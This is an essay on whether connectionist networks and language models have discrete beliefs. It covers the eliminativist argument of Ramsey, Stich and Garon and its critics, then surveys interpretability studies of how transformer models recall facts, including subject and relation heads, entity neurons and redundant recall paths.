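Ramsey and colleagues call the first premise propositional modularity, which combines three claims about beliefs. Beliefs are "functionally discrete", so a person can gain or lose one at a time. Each has a content, for example that the keys are in the refrigerator. Each can cause other beliefs and actions because of that content.

To illustrate discreteness, they describe Henry, who wakes from a nap and has completely forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator, but has forgotten nothing else. The story makes sense even though Henry could never have had the belief without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators.

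The example of Inspector Clouseau illustrates how beliefs act as causes. A butler tells Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. He may have relied on one of these beliefs or both, and people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which he used. Clouseau could have believed for months that the hotel was closed without that belief playing any part in his inference.

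Most psychological models of memory before connectionism fitted these assumptions. In a "semantic network", for example, each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete one node without changing any other memory. It also makes sense to ask which nodes were active during a search, and the search may finish without activating the node for "cats have paws".

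The third premise is harder to defend, because being wrong about something is different from believing in something that doesn't exist. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets were real. Phlogiston, which chemists once used to explain burning, was not real, because nothing in later chemistry resembles it closely enough. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates the two kinds of case and that each is a judgement call. Their argument therefore depends on how different a network's storage is from a collection of separate beliefs.

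### Two small networks

The argument applies only to networks that spread information over many weights and whose individual hidden units, the ones between input and output, do not stand for anything recognisable. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, described networks whose numbers correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use, and called them "subsymbolic". Stich, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, responded that the success of such networks would have radical consequences for folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. The argument also requires the network to be a theory of thinking itself. If the network described only the hardware that runs a mind made of separate beliefs, its success would not show that those beliefs don't exist.

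Ramsey and colleagues built a small example, Network A, which judges 16 sentences about dogs, cats and fish. Ten of the sentences are true and six are false. The network has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input unit is either on (1) or off (0), and the pattern of ones and zeros encodes the sentence. In the standard formula for such a network, the value of hidden unit *j* is

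*h*ⱼ = *f*(*b*ⱼ + *w*₁ⱼ*x*₁ + *w*₂ⱼ*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₆ⱼ*x*₁₆)

and the output is

*y* = *f*(*c* + *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + *v*₃*h*₃ + *v*₄*h*₄)

Here each *x* is an input, the *w*s and *v*s are weights, *b*ⱼ and *c* are fixed amounts called biases, and *f* converts any number to one between 0 and 1. An output near 1 means "true" and one near 0 means "false". Everything the network has learned is in 73 numbers: 64 weights into the hidden units, four weights out of them, and five biases. Training stopped when the network consistently gave every true sentence more than 0.9 and every false one less than 0.1.

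| Sentence | Code for the subject | Code for the rest | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | True |
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 | 00110011 | True |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | False |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | True |

The sentences' codes overlap. The first two input units are on for dogs, cats and fish, so the eight weights leading out of them affect every answer. "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur" share six of their eight active input units. All four hidden units also contribute to every answer.

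Suppose Network A classifies "dogs have fur" as true, and someone asks whether its stored information that cats have fur contributed. In a semantic network, they could check whether the node for that proposition was active. In Network A, many of the weights that store the information about cats were in use, but the same weights also store the information about dogs and fish. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that the question makes no sense, because no part of the network represents only one proposition. If Clouseau's memory worked like this, there would be no fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train.

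They then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and nobody could identify any one of the differences as the new belief.

Ramsey and colleagues also use the comparison to argue that a science describing minds as networks like A and B would have no reason to use the category of people who believe that dogs have fur. In folk psychology, "believes that dogs have fur" is a projectable predicate, which means it can appear in lawlike generalisations. People who share the belief should tend to act and reason alike in some respects because they share it. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless others trained on slightly different lists. According to Ramsey and colleagues, however, these networks form a "chaotically disjunctive set", with no projectable feature in common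 that connectionist theory can describe.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two networks that start training from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn exactly the same sentences. Widespread differences between networks A and B therefore don't show that one more belief requires them. The weights of A and B also share at least one property, which is that they produce an output above 0.9 for the code for "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues could fairly reply that this only restates that both networks give the right answer. They would want a shared feature that explains the answer.

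### Objections that Ramsey and colleagues considered

Some critics said that networks like these could never be serious models of human memory. They doubted that a network could learn a few thousand propositions, let alone a few hundred thousand, or draw inferences from what it had learned. Ramsey and colleagues replied that Network A did generalise a little. It correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither sentence was in its training set. They added that the objection did not affect their argument, which was conditional on such networks being good models of memory. Language models have since removed most of the doubt about scale.

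The critics also said that people can learn one fact at a time. We can tell Henry where the keys are, whereas Network A would need retraining. A language model is more like Henry in this respect, because a user can put the fact in the prompt. But this doesn't change the weights, so the model won't have the fact in the next conversation unless someone supplies it again.

#### A hidden code

A more serious objection is that the network may store its propositions separately in a way that nobody has noticed. A computer may scatter the parts of one sentence in a document across many memory addresses, and someone looking at the memory would struggle to find the sentence. But a person who knew the system well enough could erase that sentence without changing any of the others.

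Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out a code of this sort in their networks, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their case. They replied that the bare possibility was no threat, and that critics had to show such a code was likely. That was reasonable in 1990, but it means the second premise is an empirical claim about each network. Nobody can establish it for a language model just by observing that the model has billions of unlabeled weights.

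#### Activation patterns

Other critics proposed looking for the code in the values of the hidden units. For the input "Dogs have fur", Ramsey and colleagues print Network A's values as 21, 75, 73 and 12, apparently in hundredths. These four numbers define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each sentence has its own point, and perhaps that point is the belief.

Ramsey and colleagues answered that activation patterns don't last the way beliefs do. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they weren't thinking about it. The network has a given activation pattern only while it is processing the corresponding sentence, and it can have only one such pattern at a time, whereas a person has a huge number of beliefs at once.

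A further problem is that false sentences produce activation patterns too. Network A has a point for "Fish have legs", which it classifies as false, so reaching a point is more like considering a sentence than believing it. Whether the network accepts a sentence depends on where the point lies. The output unit computes a weighted sum of the four hidden values, so the points for true and false sentences must fall on opposite sides of a boundary in the four-dimensional space. Network A therefore has a simple truth direction, of the kind that researchers use probes to look for in language models. This makes it easier to argue that the network has occurrent beliefs, but it doesn't provide a separate standing belief for each fact.

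The reply about duration is also less decisive for language models than for Network A. A transformer keeps activations for every token in its prompt, so it can hold many pieces of information from one conversation at once. The reply still applies to facts like the Colosseum's location, which the model retains even when nothing in the prompt concerns Italy.

#### Dispositions

The natural next step is to identify a standing belief with the network's disposition to produce a certain activation pattern. Just as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even when there is no water nearby, Network A is disposed to produce the "Dogs have fur" pattern even when it is processing something else.

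Ramsey and colleagues accepted that these dispositions last, but denied that they are separate causes, because the same weights underlie all of them. They argued that it therefore makes no sense to say that the disposition concerning the train was active in one of Clouseau's inferences while the disposition concerning the hotel was idle. This is a good reply if beliefs must be causes that can act one at a time, but dispositionalists such as Schwitzgebel don't claim that they must be.

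### The later debate

The philosopher Andy Clark tried to show that individual beliefs can be causes even in a network that stores everything together. His test was whether the person would have acted without the belief. If I see a car crash and call the emergency services, my belief that there was a crash caused the call, because I wouldn't have called without it. My belief that cats have fur didn't cause the call, because I would have called anyway. The test doesn't require each belief to have its own part of the network.

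Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* returns to the Clouseau example in reply. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The belief about the train would then fail Clark's test even though it caused his conclusion. This objection is sound, and researchers who experiment on language models face the same difficulty when they disturb one component and later components compensate for it.

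In *Associative Engines*, Clark denied that beliefs need to be straightforward causes. He adopted most of Dennett's interpretationism. To avoid counting giant lookup tables and remote-controlled bodies as believers, he added that a believer must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept in the past, and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving its concepts. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, objected that his cat surely couldn't make such a judgment, yet several members of his family would insist that it had beliefs. A chatbot that corrects its own earlier use of a word seems to do better than the cat on that condition, though presumably not on the one about consciousness.

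#### Can a distributed belief be separate?

Forster and Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), attacked the second premise. They took Ramsey and colleagues to assume that activating the units and connections that encode one representation must also activate every other representation that those units and connections encode. They offered a small network as a counterexample. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes it as a simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

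Network A allows something similar. Two of its input units, the ninth and tenth, are off in all 16 original sentences and on in "Fish have eggs". Someone could therefore teach Network A that fish have eggs by changing only the eight weights leading out of those two units, and its answers to the original 16 sentences would stay exactly the same. Ramsey and colleagues could reply that these eight weights affect only the new sentence, so the part that can be changed separately is not really distributed. The method also depends on how the sentences happen to be coded, and wouldn't work for "Cats have legs", whose active input units are all used in other sentences. Still, the example shows that a network can gain a belief much as Henry does, even if ordinary training would have changed every weight.

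The dispute is more about whether a network stores many items in the same weights than about whether it spreads each item across many weights. In an abstract on PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for a related paper, Daniel Haybron argues that any problem with explaining a network's behaviour by selected pieces of its stored information comes from this sharing of weights, called superposition. This seems right, since only sharing makes it hard to change one belief without disturbing another.

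#### Egan's reply

Egan's objection is more general. Although a network has no discrete part for each proposition, a proposition's representation may still have a causal role. To rule this out, Ramsey and colleagues would need to show that only discrete parts can be causes, and they offer no argument for this.

Egan supports the point with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Molecular geneticists treat the gene as a distinct thing that causes the disease. Its complicated chemical structure may have no special significance in biochemistry and may not appear in any biochemical law, but nobody concludes that the gene is not a cause. In the same way, beliefs could be separate causes in psychology even if they look like an arbitrary jumble of weights to someone studying the network.

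The analogy works well against the claim that a belief must correspond to a neat part, but less well against the Clouseau case. Geneticists can tell one gene's effects from another's, for instance by comparing people who differ in one gene. If two beliefs depend on exactly the same weights, we need a comparable way to tell their effects apart. Egan shows that there could be one, but experimenters would have to find it.

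Egan also doubts that ordinary people assume anything about how the mind stores beliefs. Children can ascribe beliefs competently by about age six, and there is no evidence that they have views on whether a belief occupies one place in the head. On Egan's "minimalist" reading, folk psychology requires only that beliefs be internal states with contents and effects. A robot that Martians operate by remote control fails this requirement, however human its behaviour, because its behaviour comes from the Martians' states. A language model running on its own hardware is not remotely controlled in this way.

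According to Egan, even Henry's case needs qualification. In Egan's version, Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone. He then also no longer believes that he unplugged something, or that nobody can reach him by phone. Beliefs therefore come and go in small clusters, so in a fair test of a language model, we should expect a change to one belief to change some others too.

Martin Davies makes a related argument about concepts. He argues that a thinker who has the concept of coffee must use one common inner state in every thought about coffee. In one of Smolensky's networks, coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar produce different activation patterns with only a family resemblance between them, so on Davies's view such a network would have no concepts and hence no beliefs. Egan replies that people ordinarily have no opinion about what having a concept requires inside the head. Davies's requirement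 comes from the theory that the mind manipulates symbols, so it is unsurprising that networks of a different kind fail it.

#### Stich's second thoughts

Stich came to doubt the third premise. Even if folk psychology makes many false claims about beliefs, we need a theory of how words refer to conclude that "belief" refers to nothing. On a simple theory, a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything people say about them. Minor mistakes about almost anything would then imply that it doesn't exist. The philosopher William Lycan preferred a theory on which "belief" could refer to a real inner state even if people were wrong about most of its properties. But then it is unclear why "phlogiston" didn't refer to oxygen all along.

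Ramsey and colleagues had said the truth must lie somewhere in between. By the time of *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich thought that when a theory turns out to be seriously wrong, there is usually no definite answer to whether its terms refer. If so, "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false. He added that even a definite answer would be of little interest, because it would depend on quirks in how people use the word "refer".

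Stich still thought it worthwhile to find out how much of folk psychology is true. In the 1994 review he added that philosophers should stop guessing what ordinary people think about beliefs and collect evidence. For language models, his second thoughts suggest asking which of the usual features of belief a model's states have, and treating whether to call them beliefs as secondary. Herrmann and Levinstein are similarly practical. They think that if no internal states of a language model meet their conditions, describing the model as having beliefs would probably not be very useful.

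### Which accounts of belief the argument threatens

The argument is most damaging to representationalists who think each belief is a separate stored sentence. Ramsey notes in *Belief and cognitive architecture* (1992) that both sides of the original debate linked belief to the mind's architecture. Fodor defended the existence of beliefs by arguing that the mind manipulates symbols, while Ramsey and Stich argued that some forms of connectionism support eliminativism. If a language model stores facts as Network A does, it has no stored sentences that could count as beliefs under Fodor's theory.

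Other representationalists can allow for beliefs in distributed storage. Someone who thinks beliefs are like a map already accepts that one structure can carry many contents. Egan's position is also a form of representationalism in this report's sense, since it requires internal states with contents and effects but not a separate vehicle for each. On either view, we would still need evidence that a model's shared states have the right effects.

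Dispositionalism and interpretationism mostly avoid this argument. Stich says that the argument cannot start if Dennett is right, because then no discovery about a believer's internal workings could conflict with its having beliefs. The same is true of Schwitzgebel's account. On these views, however, there may be no answer to the question of which belief Clouseau used. Many people would find that odd in Clouseau's case, though perhaps less odd in a language model's.

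An AI system that stores a character's beliefs and desires as text fits propositional modularity easily. In the simulated town that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, someone could delete the line about the Valentine's Day party from a character's file without changing the rest. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that developers designed these written states to behave as folk psychology expects beliefs and desires to. The argument from distributed storage, however, concerns what the underlying model knows from training.

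Even people who reject the argument have a practical interest in whether language models satisfy propositional modularity. A developer who wants to correct one false belief, or to read off whether a model believes one particular statement, needs some way to separate that belief from the rest. Several questions about current models are therefore open to experiment:

- How much do different facts rely on the same components? Circuit studies measure what each component contributes to an answer, and can show how closely a model's storage resembles Network A's.
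- Can researchers change one belief at a time? *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) proposed a test much like Henry's case, which checks whether changing one belief also changes the beliefs it entails and leaves unrelated ones alone.
- Does the model have a hidden code of the sort that Ramsey and colleagues conceded would undermine their argument? A truth direction might be part of one, if the model uses it and it works across subjects.
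- When a model could reach a conclusion from either of two facts, can researchers find out which it used, even if the other would have served as a backup?
- Do separately trained models that know dogs have fur share any internal feature that explains their answers?

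## Circuit studies of how a model recalls a fact

In Network A, all four hidden units contributed to every answer, so nobody could point to the part that held the belief about dogs. Language models have more specialised parts. Researchers who study a model's circuits, the groups of components that together produce a behaviour, can identify attention heads that make countries or sports more likely as answers. Chughtai and colleagues did this for factual recall, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 106 prompts by hand for ten relations, such as "is in the country of" and "plays the sport of". They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions, and it was usually first.

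### Subject enrichment and direct logit attribution

Kevin Meng and colleagues had already found that recall begins at the subject's last token, where early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the vector. This process is called subject enrichment. In the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", the vector at "Colosseum" gains information about Italy, Rome and much else. A position in these models receives no information from later positions, so enrichment at "Colosseum" cannot depend on the word "country", which indicates which fact the prompt asks for.

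Chughtai and colleagues studied how this information then reaches the final word, "of", where the model makes its prediction. They mainly used direct logit attribution, which calculates how much one component's output adds to a token's logit, such as that of "Italy". They subtracted the component's average contribution across the whole vocabulary, so a positive score means that the component adds more to that token's logit than to the average token's.

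They also extended the method. An attention head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from different positions in the prompt, so its contribution to a logit splits by position too. Leaving aside rescaling,

contribution of a head to logit(*w*) = *a*₁(*v*₁·*u*) + *a*₂(*v*₂·*u*) + … + *a*ₜ(*v*ₜ·*u*)

where *a*ₖ is the head's attention weight on position *k*, *v*ₖ is the vector it carries over from there, and *u* is the fixed vector for token *w*. Adding the terms for "The Colosseum" gives the subject's share of the head's contribution, and adding the terms for "is in the country of" gives the relation's share. The method measures only direct effects, so a head that works by changing the input to a later layer gets no credit for it.

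### The four mechanisms

Chughtai and colleagues sorted heads by comparing these two shares for the correct answer, averaged over all prompts with the same relation. A head is a subject head for that relation if the subject's share is more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the reverse is true, and mixed otherwise. For example, a head that gets 0.50 from the subject and 0.04 from the relation is a subject head, while one that gets 0.50 and 0.10 is mixed. They admit that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

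Each subject head extracts some kind of fact from the enriched subject vector, largely regardless of the question. When Chughtai and colleagues passed the Colosseum's vector through one of these heads, its top outputs included "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman". A head that extracts sports from athletes' vectors produced "fight" for the Colosseum. Subject heads also "misfire". Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still adds substantially to the logit for "basketball". One head that usually extracts countries produced "Jordan" from Michael Jordan's vector.

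The output of relation heads depends mostly on the relation in the prompt, not on the subject. For "is in the country of", they raise the logits of many countries by similar amounts whether the prompt is about the Colosseum or the Taj Mahal. Chughtai and colleagues tested this by patching the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different subjects. Performance did not fall on average for sports, and one of the two measures fell slightly for countries.

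Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. On the Colosseum prompt, one mixed head in layer 23 added 0.96 to Italy's logit from the subject tokens and 0.30 from the relation tokens. It added less to Rome's logit. A mixed head in layer 26 added more to Rome's logit than to Italy's, 1.21 compared with 1.07, although the correct answer was a country.

In the fourth mechanism, the MLP layers at the final position raise the scores of many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one. For the Eiffel Tower, the countries they promoted most were Niger, Burkina Faso and Georgia.

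The model's final ranking for the Colosseum prompt was Italy, Albania, Rome. Albania's second place is easy to explain if part of the score goes to countries in general, but not if the model looked up a stored sentence about the Colosseum.

Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if several components each favour the right answer, differ in which other answers they favour, and overlap in their contributions to the right one. They compare it to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to "true" for even numbers, another adds 1 for multiples of 3, and "false" always gets 1.5. "True" wins only for multiples of 6, where it scores 2, though neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6.

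### A worked sum

In this example with invented numbers, the only possible answers are Italy, Rome, Spain and France. Subject heads add 2 each to Italy and Rome, and relation heads add 1.5 each to Italy, Spain and France.

| | Italy | Rome | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit from subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability from subject heads alone | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Logit from relation heads | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
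| Probability from relation heads alone | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Total logit | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability from both | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Adding logits multiplies odds, so each group of heads multiplies the odds by its own factor. The odds of Italy over Spain are exp(2) ≈ 7.4, entirely because of the subject heads. The odds of Italy over Rome are exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5, entirely because of the relation heads. So the subject heads determine which country the model favors, and the relation heads only favor countries over other kinds of answers. The relation heads would contribute the same numbers if the prompt were about the Eiffel Tower.

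### How much each mechanism contributes

Across the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. Chughtai and colleagues left out several components that lowered this logit, so the percentages are shares of the positive contributions only.

They also removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the output and measured how much the model's loss rose. Removing only the direct contribution prevents later components from compensating. For "is in the country of", the loss was 0.51 before anything was removed. If this is the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, the model typically gave the right answer a probability of 60%.

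| Mechanism removed (country prompts) | Increase in loss | Typical probability of the right country |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% |
| Subject heads | 250% | 17% |
| Relation heads | 710% | 2% |
| Mixed heads | 375% | 9% |
| MLP layers | 207% | 21% |

Removing the mechanism that contains nothing about the Colosseum therefore does the most damage. But the results vary a lot between relations. Removing subject heads raised the loss by only 17% on sports prompts, and removing relation heads raised it by only 11% on prompts about a food's main macronutrient. It is fair to say that all four mechanisms matter for countries, but this overstates the results for some other relations.

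The same three types of head appeared in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b. In Pythia-6.9b, though, relation heads often favoured the right answer. One of them promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation tokens, because information about the athlete had already moved to those tokens. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every athlete. They expect larger models to have more sophisticated circuits. Today's leading models are presumably far larger than any of these, so the clean separation between subject and relation heads may be partly a feature of small models.

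The dataset was also small and mostly covered common, clear-cut categories such as countries and sports. Chughtai and colleagues do not claim to have found every mechanism.

### Other accounts of recall

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) gives a different account of the last steps, based on prompts such as "The capital of France is" in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-2 7B. In GPT-2 small, two heads carry "France" to the final position, and a later MLP layer then moves the running total towards "Paris". The paper compares this to applying a function, get_capital(X), to the argument "France". On this account, the late MLP layer completes the lookup, whereas in Pythia-2.8b the late MLP layers mostly promote answers of the right type. The accounts overlap, since one of the two heads could also turn country names into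 capitals without the MLP.

Lv and colleagues also found that the final layer of every model they studied lowers the probability of the correct answer. They interpret this as protection against overconfidence, which would increase the training loss. If they are right, the probability a model gives to "Italy" reflects this general adjustment as well as the model's information about the Colosseum, which is a reason not to treat that probability as the model's degree of belief.

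Suppression is also common elsewhere. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines questions with several right answers, such as a request for three cities in a country. Attention promotes all three answers together, and the one due next gets the highest logit. Most attention heads help both promote and suppress tokens, so the "additive" picture should include negative contributions.

Recall also happens in different places in different model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) corrupted the subject of a prompt and restored one component at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Early MLP layers mattered most in GPT and Llama models, while early attention layers mattered more in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. However, severing those attention layers barely reduced the effect, and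 the two kinds of test agreed only when the researchers blocked the outputs of five layers at a time.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, accept the additive picture and adapt the split by source token for use with probes. They trained probes to identify which of five relations a prompt involved, using the activations just before the model names the second entity. When the probes received each head's contribution separately, they were right about 90% of the time in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, compared with 20% for guessing. When they received only what the heads took from the first entity's last token, accuracy fell to about 65%. This fits the division between subject and relation, since most of the information about the relation comes from elsewhere in the prompt. The probes' evidence was spread over more heads for some relations than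 for others.

#### Facts as a sum inside the subject's vector

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of what an enriched subject vector might look like. In this theory, a subject's vector is roughly a sum with one term per relation. The Colosseum's vector would be a term for its country, plus a term for its city, and so on. A small MLP then selects the term needed to answer the question. The paper proves that, with *N* subjects and *R* relations, vectors of length proportional to *R* log *N* are enough, so doubling the number of subjects lengthens the vectors by only a fixed amount per relation.

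They tested this on one-layer transformers that had memorised random facts about 4,096 subjects. When they changed one term in a subject's vector, the model's answer to the corresponding question changed and its other answers stayed mostly the same. They then froze the MLP, made up a new set of facts and wrote them into the subjects' vectors. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training, so the MLP had learned to select facts rather than store them.

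In these toy models, each fact is spread over many numbers and each number helps store many facts, yet an experimenter can change one fact at a time. This is close to the hidden code that Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded would undermine their argument. But the causal evidence comes only from the toy models. In five pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues showed that linear probes could often recover a subject's attributes from its vector, most reliably between halfway and four-fifths of the way through the layers. They did not show that the models use the attributes in this form.

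The theory also predicts that to answer "Who is the mother of the wife of X?" in one pass, a model needs either an MLP that grows with the total number of facts or vectors that grow with *R*², because the vector for X must hold the answer to every two-step question about X. If the model can write down the wife's name first, each step is a one-step lookup. A model might therefore recall a fact when asked directly, fail to combine it with another fact in a single pass, and use it easily in a chain of thought.

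### Entity cells and "knowledge neurons"

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report the most compact mechanism in this literature. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. They looked for single MLP neurons that respond strongly and consistently to prompts about one entity, such as Barack Obama, regardless of the question. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the best candidates for 200 popular entities were in the first six layers.

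Suppressing the candidate neuron damaged recall about its entity but not about others in 131 of the 200 cases. Suppressing a neuron means multiplying its activation by a negative number, a stronger intervention than switching it off. When Obama's neuron was suppressed, the model's recall score for him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump barely changed.

To test activation instead of suppression, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of all the entities, and activated one entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer when they included the name, its top five predictions included a correct answer 63.3% of the time. With no neuron activated, or with another entity's, the figure was 1.8%. They chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, which somewhat inflates the 63.3% figure. In Llama-3.1-8B,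 only 40 neurons passed the suppression test, and only 5 of those passed the activation test.

Even in Qwen2.5-7B, each belief does not have its own neuron. Obama's neuron affects recall of his wife, birthplace and party, so at most it represents Obama. Yona and colleagues describe such neurons as giving access to distributed circuits. Some neurons on their list are not specific to one entity. The city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, and Troy and Helen of Troy share another.

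Claims to have found neurons for individual facts have held up less well. In 2022, Dai and colleagues identified "knowledge neurons" in BERT, an older kind of language model, by scoring each neuron's influence on the answer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applies the same method to 20 prompts in a model that predicts the next word. Many of the same neurons came up for "Paris", "Berlin" and "Jupiter", which would be strange if each stored a particular fact. Zeroing the top 20 neurons *raised* the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. *Darkness Visible* attributes this to the neurons making common function words more likely, so that they influence the answer without storing it. The result may not apply to BERT, which processes text in both directions.

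### Redundant paths

Chughtai and colleagues mostly studied what happens at the end of the prompt. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied which layers subject enrichment needs. For each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they used 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the answer is "German".

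The first of their method's two steps is to find the earliest layer at which Merkel's vector is good enough for the model to answer correctly. They copy her vector from one layer into all later layers, so that it isn't processed further, and check whether the model still answers "German". On average, this worked from layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

They then look for layers that the model can skip on the way there. They run the model on a matching prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and save the vectors at his name. In the Merkel run, they pass her vector directly from one layer to another and fill the layers in between with Gates's vectors. If the model still answers "German", it did not need those layers. They make each jump as long as possible to find a short list of layers that is enough for the right answer, and call this list a minimal path.

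They searched for alternative paths by repeating the procedure without requiring the path to end by the layer found in the first step.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the main path, counting the initial embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
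| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Facts with a working hybrid of the two paths | 35.4% | 32.8% |

Redundancy is probably higher than measured, since the search looks for only two paths per fact and can miss others. But Hochman and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether a model uses the alternative paths when researchers don't intervene. The paths may be leftovers from training. Their measured depth depends on the method. When Hochman and colleagues stopped filling the skipped layers with information about the wrong person, Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9.

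They also found that the vector at the end of a path often isn't sufficient without the earlier steps. When they gave the later layers Merkel's finished vector but replaced all the earlier ones, the answer was wrong for 44.5% of main paths in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen. Some of the information seems to reach later words in the prompt before the vector is finished.

### Which part could be the belief?

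A representationalist looking for the belief that the Colosseum is in Italy has at least four candidate vehicles.

| Candidate | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| One component, such as a head or neuron | Researchers can find it and switch it off | Heads serve many subjects and misfire; the best single neurons represent an entity, not a fact about it |
| The enriched vector at "Colosseum" | It carries the fact before any question, and later components use it | It carries many facts at once, lasts only while the model processes the text, and often isn't sufficient without earlier steps |
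| The summed vector at "of" | It settles the answer | It mixes information about the Colosseum with pushes towards countries in general |
| The weights | They last between conversations | The same weights serve many facts, and nobody can yet read off one fact from them |

The summed vector is the least plausible of these candidates, even though it is the only place where "Italy" reliably scores highest. It shows that the model is about to write "Italy", but a model that was copying a sentence or answering as a badly informed character could have much the same vector, whatever its information about the Colosseum. Once the contributions are added together, the total doesn't show which of them came from information about the Colosseum.

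If the model has an occurrent belief about the Colosseum, the enriched vector is the best place to look for it. The model relies on this vector: when Hochman and colleagues replaced the subject's vector with another subject's from the end of the main path onwards, more than 99% of answers failed. Several different heads draw on it, and it is specific to the Colosseum. It contains many facts together, which is a problem if beliefs are stored sentences but not if they are like maps. The main weakness of this proposal is that the evidence so far mostly concerns one-word answers. A vector that only made "Italy" more likely after the word "Colosseum" could pass the same tests, since a subject head's push towards "Italy" does not distinguish being *in* Italy from having something to do with Italy.

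The vector disappears when the model moves on to other text, so a standing belief would have to be in the weights that produce it. In the simplest case, according to Beckmann, one weight could link a feature for Michael Jordan to a feature for basketball. But Beckmann also notes that every such multiplication has two mathematically equivalent descriptions, one as recalling stored information and one as combining inputs into a pattern. To tell them apart, he suggests measuring how far each output depends on a single input:

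connectivity ratio = (largest weight into the output) / (sum of all weights into it)

with all the weights taken as positive. A ratio near 1 would suggest recall. If no such measure separates the two cases in real models, then "the weights store this fact" is partly a choice of description.

Links in the weights also run in one direction. Chughtai and colleagues use this to explain the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Training strengthens the route from A to B but not the reverse route. People also have trouble recalling some things backwards, but someone who believes that A is B can usually recognise that B is A. If a model could not do so even when given both names, that would suggest that it associates A with B but does not believe they are the same.

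#### Pushes that ignore the Colosseum

In Pythia-2.8b, relation heads and late MLP layers supply more than half of the push towards the right answer. They push towards Italy about as strongly when the prompt is about the Taj Mahal as when it is about the Colosseum. Arguably, this push is still part of the belief, just as the words "is in" are part of the sentence "The Colosseum is in Italy" even though they aren't specific to the Colosseum.

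A better test of whether a component is part of the belief is whether it would have to change for the model to believe that the Colosseum was in Spain. Either the enriched vector or the way subject heads extract a country from it would have to change. The relation heads could stay the same, since they promote Spain about as much as Italy. They help the model answer the question, much as understanding the word "country" helps a person answer it, but they are not part of what the model believes about the Colosseum. Removing them did the most damage on country prompts even though they have the weakest claim to being part of the belief, so the size of a component's contribution is a poor guide to whether it belongs.

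The test is less conclusive for larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, some relation heads carry information about the subject, so they would change along with the belief.

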